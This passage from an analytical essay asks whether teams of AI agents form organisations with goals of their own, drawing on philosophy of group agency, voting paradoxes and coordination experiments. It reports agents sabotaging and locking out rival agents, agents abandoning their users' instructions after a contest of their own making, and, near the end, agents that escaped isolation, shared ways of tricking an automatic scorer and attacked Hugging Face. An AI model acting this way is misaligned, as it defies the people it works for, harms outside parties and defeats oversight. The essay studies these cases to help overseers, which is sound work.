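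The objection therefore doesn't hold for agent teams in general, though it does hold for teams with a fixed lead and fixed roles. It also applies partly to the Navier–Stokes group, despite its size, because people outside the group made many of the decisions about how to organise it. OpenAI split the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Its staff then moved agents over from other problems, replaced the underlying model partway through, and used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them among the groups.

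### One model talking to itself

When every agent in a team runs on the same model, a sceptic could argue that the team has only one member. On that view, the agents' conversation is more like one person making notes than a meeting.

Shen and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this directly. They compared their consultancy with a single agent on the same model, which they told to imagine a discussion among the members of a consultancy before writing its proposal. If a team were just a model talking to itself, the two should have performed alike. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' ethics scores were about 0.48 lower than the single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1, and their business scores were higher. Splitting the work among separate agents evidently had an effect that imagining a discussion didn't reproduce.

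With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores on the consulting tasks shrank to less than 0.05, so a difference in behaviour is not a dependable sign of separate members. The objection still fails, because a committee of people is still a committee when it reaches the conclusion that each member would have reached alone.

A better reply is that copies of a model can know different things, because whoever designs the team controls what goes into each context window. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) recommends deliberately dividing information between agents and having some of them challenge others' work. An agent seeing a draft for the first time can find a mistake that its author missed, even if both run on the same model.

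CCO theory gives a more radical answer. Dobusch and Schoeneborn hold that an organisation consists of acts of communication rather than individual members, so it matters little how many distinct minds produce the messages. Readers who find this implausible for human organisations are unlikely to find it more convincing for AI agents.

Part of the objection is still right. When 18 of Anthropic's agents gave their working copies of a game the same name, their decisions matched but were not linked. To count two decisions as linked, an observer needs some reason to think that one agent would have acted differently without the other's message. Agreement between copies of a single model is weak evidence of such influence.

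### No stake and no way out

Employees depend on their organisation for a wage and can resign if they dislike it, whereas an agent gains nothing when its team succeeds and cannot leave to work elsewhere. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) conclude that a team of agents is "still fundamentally different from a human organization". They note that a firm's managers determine its goals and that contracts give its staff incentives. In an agent system, the user or provider determines the goals, and a reward function (a rule for scoring behaviour) provides the incentives.

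They may well be right, but agent teams could still be organisations of another kind. An army of conscripts is an organisation, although its soldiers did not choose to join and cannot leave. Anonymous is nearly the opposite, since its supporters have no contract and come and go as they like. None of the three criteria includes a stake or a right to leave. Agents can sometimes decline to take part, as a few did in the consultancy, though this is much less than being able to resign.

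The objection does weaken reasoning from human organisations to agent teams. When volunteers keep a charity going for ten years, their persistence is a sign of commitment, but an agent team may keep going only because nobody has switched it off. The INSEAD argument has a similar weakness. Giving members a reason to contribute is among the main problems of human organisation, and for agents the developer has largely dealt with it before the team exists.

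### Part of the company that runs it

Being part of the company that deploys it does not rule out an agent team being an organisation, even if the team is just a piece of equipment or at most a department. A hospital's emergency department belongs to the hospital but has its own rota and rules, and often its own reputation.

It may also be unclear which company the team would belong to. Srinivasan (2026), writing about liability for harm caused by agents, describes systems in which a lead agent passes parts of a job to specialised agents, often from different companies. This looks more like a building site with several contractors than a department. The arena group shows that a collective can be highly organised without belonging to any of the organisations its members come from.

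The objection is harder to answer for a team that runs entirely inside one company, because the company can rewrite the agents' instructions, change their model or end the team without asking anyone. A hospital board can also close a department, but the staff can argue about it, and patients and other hospitals know the department and may take its side. The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof had no such recognition from outsiders, who treated their work as OpenAI's. On the evidence so far, teams like this are probably organised, but they are probably not organisations separate from their owners.

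Sunehag thinks developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and priorities with their users, even when the agents do extensive work on their own. A team that followed this rule could still score highly for linked decisions. But it would have less occasion to make commitments in its own name, and outsiders would have less reason to deal with it as an actor.

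## What a goal of the group's own would be

A team can be well organised and still have no aim beyond the one its owner gave it, which seems to have been true of the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof. To recognise a further aim, an overseer would need to know what a group's aim consists of. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, usually with companies, courts or pairs of friends in mind. The question is harder to settle because people use the word "goal" for at least five different things.

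### Five uses of one word

Suppose the invented loan team keeps running for six months. The bank employee assigned it to market a personal loan, and anyone can find this task in the instructions.

The members also have their own aims, which can conflict with one another. The budget agent tries to keep spending down, and the compliance agent tries to keep the letters lawful. These aims come from the agents' role instructions and perhaps from the model's training.

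The plan file now begins with a written aim, "we help overdrawn customers get back on their feet". The agents may cite this sentence every day or never open the file again.

The team may also have an aim that its behaviour follows. The bank employee deletes overdrawn customers from the mailing list, and within a week the research agent has added a group called "customers with irregular balances", mostly the same people. The employee deletes that group too, and the writing agent proposes an advertisement on the overdraft page of the bank's app. The team keeps finding new ways to reach overdrawn customers when the employee blocks the old ones.

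Finally, the letters have the side effect of prompting so many calls that the bank's phone lines jam every Monday. The team causes the jams as reliably as it reaches overdrawn customers, but when the bank hires more operators and the queues disappear, no agent does anything to bring them back.

These are easy to confuse. A harmful side effect can look like something the team intended, and a slogan in a shared file can be mistaken for the team's real purpose. Only a tracked aim could be a goal of the group's own, and even that may turn out to be the assigned task or a member's aim.

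### Beliefs, aims and a capacity to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known case that some groups are agents in their own right. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like things to be, and be able to act on its surroundings based on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three.

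This is a functional account, because it depends on what the states do and not on what they are made of. They can exist in brain cells, in circuits, or in a board of directors with its minutes. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware; a team of AI agents would run on both.

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem may well meet List's conditions for a group agent. Their shared database recorded what they had finished, their list of statements set out what remained to be proved, and their tools let them act. A database entry would count as something like a belief only if the agents behaved differently when it changed, and they presumably did, since they used the database to claim tasks. The team could then be a group agent even though its goal came entirely from Anthropic, because the conditions don't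 require an agent to choose its own goals.

List also draws on the social sciences for a reason to think that real groups meet the conditions. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as single actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, that is a provisional reason to think the agency is real. Pedestrians on the same street fail this test. Workers on strike also fail, even though they coordinate and may share an intention, because the individual strikers remain the agents. A group whose members disagree can still pass if observers need the group's aims to explain what it does overall.

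By this standard, Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents might be closer to strikers than to a firm. They all received the instruction to find flaws, and that instruction seems to explain most of what the group did.

### Whether good predictions are enough

Interpretivists think that anything that can be successfully interpreted as an agent is one, with no further fact required. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts something as an agent if an observer can predict it "usefully and voluminously" by treating it as one. This test includes people but excludes volcanoes, which an observer can predict better with physics. Deborah Tollefsen applies interpretivism to companies and similar groups in *Groups as Agents*. On this view, an interpreter assumes that the group is rational and ascribes to it the beliefs and desires that a rational agent ought to have, without needing to know first how it works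 inside.

List treats successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but not as agency itself. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, an observer who assumed that "the group wants high prices" would have predicted the rival sellers' behaviour well, but so would one who knew only that each seller sought its own profit. An interpretivist has to compare the two predictions, or they would find group aims wherever a market settles on a price.

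Groups with identical members are a harder case for interpretivism. The same four agents could staff both the loan team and a credit-card team. If each team had made a plan but not yet acted on it, an interpreter could not tell from the agents' outward behaviour which team had which plan, but could find out by reading the two teams' folders. *Explaining collective agency* defends a version of interpretivism that no longer treats the group as a black box and requires the interpreter to know about the members' own intentions. This version seems better for agent teams, because developers can usually inspect the instructions and files.

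*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) takes a more formal approach to determining when a group of language-model agents, each with its own prompt, context and objectives, acts as if it were one agent with a coherent goal. The framework can also rule this out under certain conditions, which may be more useful to an overseer. For example, if several agents debate a question to help a person reach the right answer, the person would like some assurance that the group is not working towards some other goal.

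### A commitment made together

People can share an aim without founding a company. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that a statement such as "we intend to go to the library" is true when the people concerned are jointly committed to intend it "as a body", meaning roughly that they must act, as far as they can, like a single person with that intention. They create the commitment when each of them openly expresses readiness to be bound together with the others and all of them know that this has happened. After that, nobody can cancel it by privately changing their mind.

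In one of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides not to go that far but doesn't tell the other. When a passer-by asks how far they are going, Olive says they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, so on her view a group can have an intention that none of its members personally has. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) adds that members may even have personal goals contrary to the collective one. The philosopher Michael Bratman instead builds shared intentions out of personal ones. On his account, each party intends that "we" do the thing, their plans fit together, and both know this. By that standard, Ned and Olive stopped sharing an intention as soon as they gave up on the summit.

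Gilbert supports joint commitment by pointing to how people treat one another. In one example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops together when Queenie slows down. Rom tells her off mildly and she apologises, which would make little sense if each only had a private plan to reach the same shops. If she had asked whether he minded her stopping, he would have had no complaint.

On Gilbert's theory, the sellers' explicit agreement on minimum prices in one version of the pricing game looks very like a joint commitment, but their silent price-matching in the other does not, unless posting a price counts as expressing readiness to commit. An assigned task can also become a shared intention. Gilbert describes a woman who tells two people to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning. Agents' inability to leave their team would not rule out a shared intention,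 because Gilbert holds that even someone who agrees under threat can be party to one.

It is less clear that language models can make such commitments at all. Gilbert requires each party to be ready to be bound and to express that readiness. When an agent writes "sounds good, I'll take the tests", it may be ready in some relevant sense, or it may just be producing what a colleague would write at that point. The restarted loan agents raise a further problem because, as far as any of them could tell, somebody else had agreed to the plan they followed.

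The theory also faces objections unrelated to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that many find the theory's ban on withdrawing alone too strong. Others suspect it is circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together. Even if Gilbert is right, a shared intention need not create a new agent, and List would say that the friends on the hill are still two agents.

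### Intentions that others can quote

The Montreal School looks for both the collective actor and its intention in what people write, repeat and accept on a group's behalf. Schoeneborn and colleagues explain that Taylor also distinguishes an exchange from the framework of rights and obligations around it. The organisation becomes an entity when it has a place in that framework, for example as the party to which a supplier owes a delivery.

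This makes an intention something that people achieve in talk. Cooren (2004) explored a similar idea in *The communicative achievement of collective minding*, by closely analysing excerpts from a board meeting at a drug rehabilitation centre. A researcher who follows this approach doesn't have to look for a mind behind the board. Kuhn likewise warns against explaining an organisation only by what individuals intend, because its authoritative text also takes in material from outside and is never finished.

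Applying this approach to the loan team is again an extrapolation. Under it, there would be more reason to treat the sentence about helping overdrawn customers as the team's own intention if the bank employee, and not just the agents, began to hold the team to it. The approach also explains how an intention could outlast everyone who first agreed to it, since the sentence stays in the file when an agent leaves.

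The approach is good at finding the aims a group states, but weaker on unstated aims, which would worry an overseer more. The team could cite its kindly worded sentence in every dispute while its letters kept going to the customers least able to repay. A Montreal researcher could study how the agents used the sentence and what happened as a result, but the theory offers no obvious way to decide whether the sentence or the mailing pattern is the team's real aim.

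### Three agents vote on a release

List and Pettit's case for group agents relies heavily on a puzzle about voting, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Suppose a team of three agents has to decide whether to ship a new version of a program. The team ships if and only if the tests pass and legal review is clear. Each agent has looked at the evidence and reached its own view.

| Agent | Do the tests pass? | Is legal review clear? | Should the team ship? |
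|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent says "ship" exactly when it thinks the tests pass and legal review is clear, so its own views are consistent. But the majority views conflict, because two of the three agents think the tests pass, two think legal review is clear, and two think the team should not ship.

The team can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions, or premises, and applying the rule to the results. Under this premise-based procedure, the team ships the program, although two of the three agents judge that it should not. If the agents instead vote only on whether to ship, which is a conclusion-based procedure, the same opinions lead the team not to ship.

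Legal scholars noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) sets out a common version, in which most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant not liable. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) has an example closer to software, in which a committee must decide whether a network protocol is secure and scalable enough to deploy.

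Suppose there is also a third condition, that the documentation must be complete, and each agent thinks a different one of the three has failed. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the team ships a program that every agent thinks it should hold back.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions, give all members equal weight and decide each question only from the votes on that question, in the same way for every question. When the questions are logically connected, as they are here, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. A premise-based procedure avoids this by ignoring the members' votes on the conclusion. Requiring a larger majority also prevents contradictions, but with three questions it must be more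 than two thirds. Every majority in the table is exactly two thirds, so the team would decide nothing.

The dilemma arises only when members disagree. If three agents answered both questions by tossing a coin, the contradiction would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. Three copies of one model with the same information would tend to give the same answers, so the contradiction would seldom appear. It is more likely when the team's designer gives the agents different information, for instance by showing one the test logs and another the legal correspondence.

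### Who controls the outcome

List and Pettit conclude from cases like this that an observer cannot work out a group's judgement on each question from its members' judgements on that question alone. The group needs some way to keep its own position consistent, and they think this gives it a surprising degree of autonomy. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks individuals remain in control.

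One reason is that members can vote strategically. Agent B thinks the tests pass but wants to stop the release because of the legal review. If it misreports its belief and votes "no" on the tests as well, only agent A votes that they pass, and the premise-based procedure stops the release, as B wanted. Another reason is that whoever sets the agenda can change the result. A lead agent that asks only "shall we ship?" gets the opposite answer from one that asks about the tests and the legal review.

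How far this reply applies to AI agents depends on the team. Agents that only report what they find will not vote strategically, so that part of Moen's argument may not apply to them. The point about the agenda applies more strongly to AI agents than to a human committee, because a programmer has often chosen the questions and the rule before the agents start work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related objection. The members may each intend to keep the group's position consistent, and those intentions would then explain the consistency without a group mind. In many agent teams, a short script counts the votes, so no agent needs to have that intention. But an individualist can then attribute the consistency to the intentions of the person who wrote the script. Other critics challenge the original argument. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*,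 argues that it rests on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that List and Pettit's formal conditions describe how groups do or should form judgements.

Moen still accepts that talk of group aims can be useful shorthand. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that saying a company believes something was an indirect way of saying that people in it do. Thomas Hobbes held that a group could speak only through a person or body that represented it. A scholar who models two countries as rivals with "desires" might not think that either country literally has any.

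The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* argues against treating all talk of group attitudes as metaphor, because the success of such talk in explaining things is some evidence that it is true. It adds that such talk could be true without there being a group mind that has the attitudes. This middle position is probably the most useful one for agent teams. "The team aims to reach overdrawn customers" could be true because of how the agents, their files and their rules work together, even if nothing in the team is aware of having that aim.

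### From a verdict to an aim

The vote to ship shows that a group can have a judgement separate from its members' judgements. In the version with three conditions, no agent accepts the team's conclusion, so that conclusion cannot be a summary of their opinions. At least this point holds despite Moen's objection, because a person who controls the rule need not have any view about the particular release.

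In List's terms, the judgement "the program is ready to ship" represents how things are. A goal would represent how things should be and would affect what the team did next. Suppose the upload failed after the vote. If the script simply stopped, the team would have made a judgement without pursuing a goal. If the agents repaired the connection and tried again, they would be pursuing a goal, but most likely the one somebody gave them by asking them to release the program.

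The same kind of vote could produce an aim. Suppose the three agents vote on whether reliability matters more than new features, and on whether rewriting the payment code is the best way to make the program reliable. Both pass by two votes to one, but only agent A accepts both. Under a premise-based rule, the team plans to rewrite the payment code, which only agent A favours. The plan is another written aim if it stays on a task list and no agent acts on it, but it starts to look like a goal of the group's own if the agents work on the code for weeks and find ways to continue after the user asks for something else.

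### Four tests

Four tests can help distinguish a goal of the group's own from other things people call group goals. An aim should pass all four, because the jammed phone lines would pass the first two without being a group goal. Nobody asked for the queues, and they would form every Monday no matter which agents wrote the letters.

**Nobody assigned the goal.** An overseer would have to check the task, the role instructions, the shared files that people wrote and any automatic reminders. Steps towards an assigned aim also count as assigned. The loan team's pursuit of overdrawn customers may be such a step, because the research agent had found that these customers answer loan offers more often than anyone else. The test is whether the pursuit continues without that reason. If new figures showed that students answered more often, a team that was only trying to sell loans would switch to students.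 If the team kept returning to overdrawn customers, the assigned task would no longer explain why.

None of the philosophical accounts requires that a group's own goal be one that people didn't give it. On List's account, a purpose that founders wrote for their company is still the company's own. The test excludes aims that people gave to the team because an overseer already knows them or can look them up.

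**It survives the replacement of members.** If the pursuit of overdrawn customers ends when the bank replaces the research agent, it was probably that agent's aim. A different model with an empty context window is a better test than a fresh copy of the same model, which may have the same leanings. Researchers can run such swaps far more easily on agents than on employees. If the new agent picks up the aim from a shared file and would not have had it otherwise, the aim should count as having survived. OpenAI changed the underlying model of its Navier–Stokes agents partway through and the work went on, but that goal fails the test of assignment.

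**The group corrects departures from it.** Testing this means disturbing the result and seeing whether the agents restore it, preferably more than once and in different ways. The slogan in the plan file would fail if an agent deleted it and nobody noticed. The correction also has to come from the group. If the harness blocks every letter that lacks an interest rate, every letter sent will have one, but because of the harness rather than the agents. Similarly, if a single agent acts as gatekeeper, the correction may come from that agent rather than the group, which a tester can settle by replacing it.

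Agents in the simulated consultancy cut off colleagues who objected. They could have done this to correct a departure from the group's aim, or because each remaining agent was trying to finish its own part of the job. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations, so it has to be combined with the next one.

**It predicts behaviour better than the members' aims do.** To test this, two forecasters could predict what the team will do after some change, one knowing only the supposed group aim and the other knowing each agent's instructions and aims. If the second forecaster did as well as the first, an overseer would not need the group aim. The price-matching sellers fail this test. Statistical measures can make the comparison depend less on a forecaster's skill. For example, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) treats synergy as a relation between the parts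 of a group and the whole, without assuming that the agents think as people do.

The comparison is hard to make fairly. Someone who knew everything about the agents, their files, their rules and who could write to whom could predict the team's behaviour by running a copy of it, without mentioning a group aim. This is consistent with List and Pettit's view, since they accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they are organised. The sensible comparison is therefore with what an overseer could realistically know about the members. Reading the instructions will usually be enough for three agents, but with ten thousand agents and millions of messages, an overseer might predict more from a single sentence about the group's aim than from anything they could work out from the individual agents.

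## Measuring whether agents act as a whole

Researchers can partly compare a group with its members using arithmetic, without guessing at their aims. They record what each agent does and what the group does, then check which record better predicts the group's next step. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl built a test on this idea and ran it on hundreds of small groups.

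### Information that only the group has

The test relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a friend looks at the coin and reports it truthfully, the report and the coin share one bit. If the friend guesses without looking, they share none. For any two quantities X and Y, the formula is

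I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ),

where p stands for probability and the sum covers every combination of values. When X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero.

Riedl applies this to predictions over time. Let Xₖ(t) be what agent k does at time t, and let V(t) be a single number that describes the whole group at that time, such as the total of its members' guesses. For predictions one step ahead, the score is

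S = I(V(t); V(t+1)) − Σₖ I(Xₖ(t); V(t+1)).

The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The formula then subtracts what each agent's behaviour separately predicts about that next state. Anything left over is information about the group's future that its members don't carry individually, which information theorists call synergy.

In a two-agent example, each agent shows a 0 or a 1 that looks like a coin toss from one moment to the next, but whenever one agent changes its digit, the other does too. Whether the digits match therefore stays fixed throughout a run. V records whether they match, and both cases are equally likely at the start. Seeing only that agent A shows a 1 reveals nothing about V, because agent B is equally likely to show a 0 or a 1. Each agent's digit alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about V at the next step. Knowing V now gives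 1 bit, because V does not change, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The score does not depend on how the agents keep their bits synchronised. They could message each other before every change, or both follow the same random signal without communicating.

Agreement, by contrast, lowers the score. Suppose a coin toss at the start of the run fixes a bit, both agents show that bit throughout, and V is that bit. V still predicts itself perfectly, but each agent also predicts V perfectly, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Ten such agents would score −9. Riedl acknowledges that this redundancy can push the score below zero even when the group has synergy, and therefore uses several other measures alongside the score.

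### Ten agents guess a number

In Riedl's game, each agent guesses a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents never see one another's guesses and don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard because a sensible strategy for one player fails when everybody adopts it. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and they all lower their numbers in the next round. They need to respond differently from one another, but nobody has told them who should do what.

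In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas, each with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. V was the gap between the group's total and the target.

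Taken together, the groups had more synergy than chance would produce, which Riedl estimated by shuffling the data. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce. An overseer therefore could not use the score to tell whether a particular team was acting as a whole.

The score was positive in all three conditions, but the statistical evidence was weakest for the agents that thought about one another. Those groups were also more redundant, which helps explain the weaker evidence. They were the only groups clearly above zero on another measure, how much any three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error. But adding a third agent to the most informative pair added almost no information, so Riedl thinks the agents had mostly adapted to the same feedback. The agents in these groups also differed from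 one another more consistently, as if they had settled into roles.

None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. That makes sense for this game, because the agents have to aim for the same total while contributing differently to it. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results. Agents on a small Llama model mostly kept swinging between too high and too low, and agents on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless private reasoning. These results all come from one game, and Riedl notes that synergy also appears in very simple systems.

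The agents exchanged no messages, which counts against the view that agents must converse before they can act as a unit. A Montreal scholar could reply that "too high" is a text that every agent responds to, but this reply relies on the broad definition of communication that makes the theory hard to test. A better reply is that the groups were not organisations, because no agent could cite an earlier decision to another agent, object to a decision or speak for the group. On this evidence, a shared signal is enough for some integration, but conversation may still be necessary for an organisation.

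### Conventions that no agent set out to create

Agents can also settle on a common rule when each deals with only one other agent at a time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

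Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and groups of up to 200 agents were about as quick.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when agents had shown no preference for them at the start. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third choice they picked it about 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, but an agent with the swapped history chose Q in only 45 per cent. This small preference for M grew as agents met others that already favoured it.

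Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. The agents' first choices were unbiased, but the researchers found the bias by giving a single model different histories and recording its answers, so the individual agents already had it. The group was needed to produce the histories that triggered it. A safety test that questions each agent once, with an empty memory, would miss it.

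The researchers also added agents that always played the rival letter, and measured how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A convention can therefore survive the replacement of some members, but this is not evidence that the group wants to keep it, because each agent is only trying to match its next partner.

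De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia experimented with larger groups in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026. They gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

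For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option followed the curve

P(m) = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1).

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β is the "majority force", the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option and 20 the second, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks the leading option with a probability just under the 60 per cent share it already has, so the lead tends to shrink. With β = 3, the probability is 77 per cent, and the lead grows. Larger groups need a higher β to reach full agreement, about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

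For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how many agents could agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size they tried. All of these models are now old. The researchers compare the limits with the 150 to 300 people in an informal human group, but *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that the limit comes from perception and has little to do with social life. It finds that agents read a strong majority correctly at any group size and have trouble only with a narrow majority in a long list.

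De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the result shows "a basic ingredient is in place" (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). It does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks, because the experiment had no tasks to divide and no right answer to find. It also doesn't show that they share a norm, because an agent can copy the majority without thinking that anyone ought to. According to *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a norm exists when members behave in a certain way and also hold expectations about what others do and what one ought to do.

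### How well agents combine their work

Anthropic's August 2026 study, the source of the bug-hunting and pricing experiments, used rougher measures on more realistic work. The bug-hunting agents that shared a forum and those that worked alone found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. But the agents on the forum didn't depend on one another's work, and when one missed a flaw, it didn't harm the rest.

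In a harder test, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a game together. It tracked how many of their proposed changes were merged into the shared code and how much agents worked on files that others had mostly written. With 80 agents, groups on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups on Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of their changes and worked substantially on one another's files. An overseer who looked only at merged changes would have mistaken agents that worked separately for close collaborators. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

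Another experiment tested whether groups could pool what they knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only single agents held pointed to the right one. The group had enough information to choose correctly, but no single member did. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups on the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents certainly influenced one another, but mostly by repeating what they all already knew.

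Anthropic also ran groups whose members had incompatible instructions. Three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Anthropic did 120 runs per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

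In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which version performed best, and the losers accepted the result and gave up on their own users' instructions. Of the behaviour in the study, this comes closest to a group goal, because nobody had asked for a contest and the agents put its outcome above their assigned tasks. But the agent writing in Rust expected to win, and in its private reasoning it described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The agreement may therefore have been a bargain between three separate parties rather than a goal they shared.

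Uniform behaviour is even weaker evidence that agents act as a whole. When Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the others, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. In a separate test, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. The agents in each group were probably just behaving alike, as the 18 that used the same name for their working copies did, even though both groups look unified from outside. Riedl's score would count this similarity as redundancy, not synergy.

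### Changing the agents and keeping the record

A two-way version of the replacement test could establish whether a pattern belongs to the agents or to what they have written down, which none of these experiments can do. For the invented loan team, a researcher would give the team's folder and old messages to new agents, then give the original agents a blank folder. Each group might or might not keep pursuing overdrawn customers, so there are four possible results.

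| New agents, old record | Original agents, blank record | Likely source of the pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stop | The record |
| Stop | Continue | The agents |
| Stop | Stop | The agents and the record together |
| Continue | Continue | Something common to both, such as the assigned task |

We would expect the third row from the Montreal School's loop between conversation and text. The fourth row calls for caution, because a pursuit that continues after both changes may be what any competent team would do with that task.

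Nobody appears to have run this test on a team's shared record. The closest experiment swapped the memories of individual agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents with different personas in a simulated social network and gave them no goal. The agents could post publicly, send private messages or form groups, and each wrote its own memory. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point. Each time, the agents talked widely at first, then settled into a few lasting pairs. Many of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability could explain, though this last result held only for the main combination of model and personas.

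Swapping either the persona or the accumulated memory between 20 pairs of agents moved an agent's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards its partner's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. The two effects add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because an agent's memories also reflect its persona. The agents all ran on the same model, so text accounted for almost all the differences between them.

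The reverse half of the replacement test, which gives the original agents a blank folder, is informative only when each agent has its own memory or the agents run on different models. If the loan team's agents restart every night with empty context windows and keep no private notes, the original agents are no different from new ones once the folder is blank.

The result of changing a team's members also depends on how much of the record the researcher keeps. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested replacing a departing agent's experience with a short note it wrote. All six models lost knowledge at each handover, and a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single continuing agent stood after four "lives". Having an agent that could read the full record write the note instead recovered most of the loss. If a team's aim seems to vanish when its members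 change, the cause may therefore only be a poor summary.

### What the OpenAI logs show

The largest known case of agents organising themselves happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

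The best account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had the messages and the records of about 1,300 individual runs, including the agents' private reasoning. There was so much text that they had to leave most of the classifying to AI agents, so many of their counts are rough.

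Most of the agents that started the message board had received exercises that were impossible to solve because of a mistake. They began to share ways of tricking the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. One agent became the main coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

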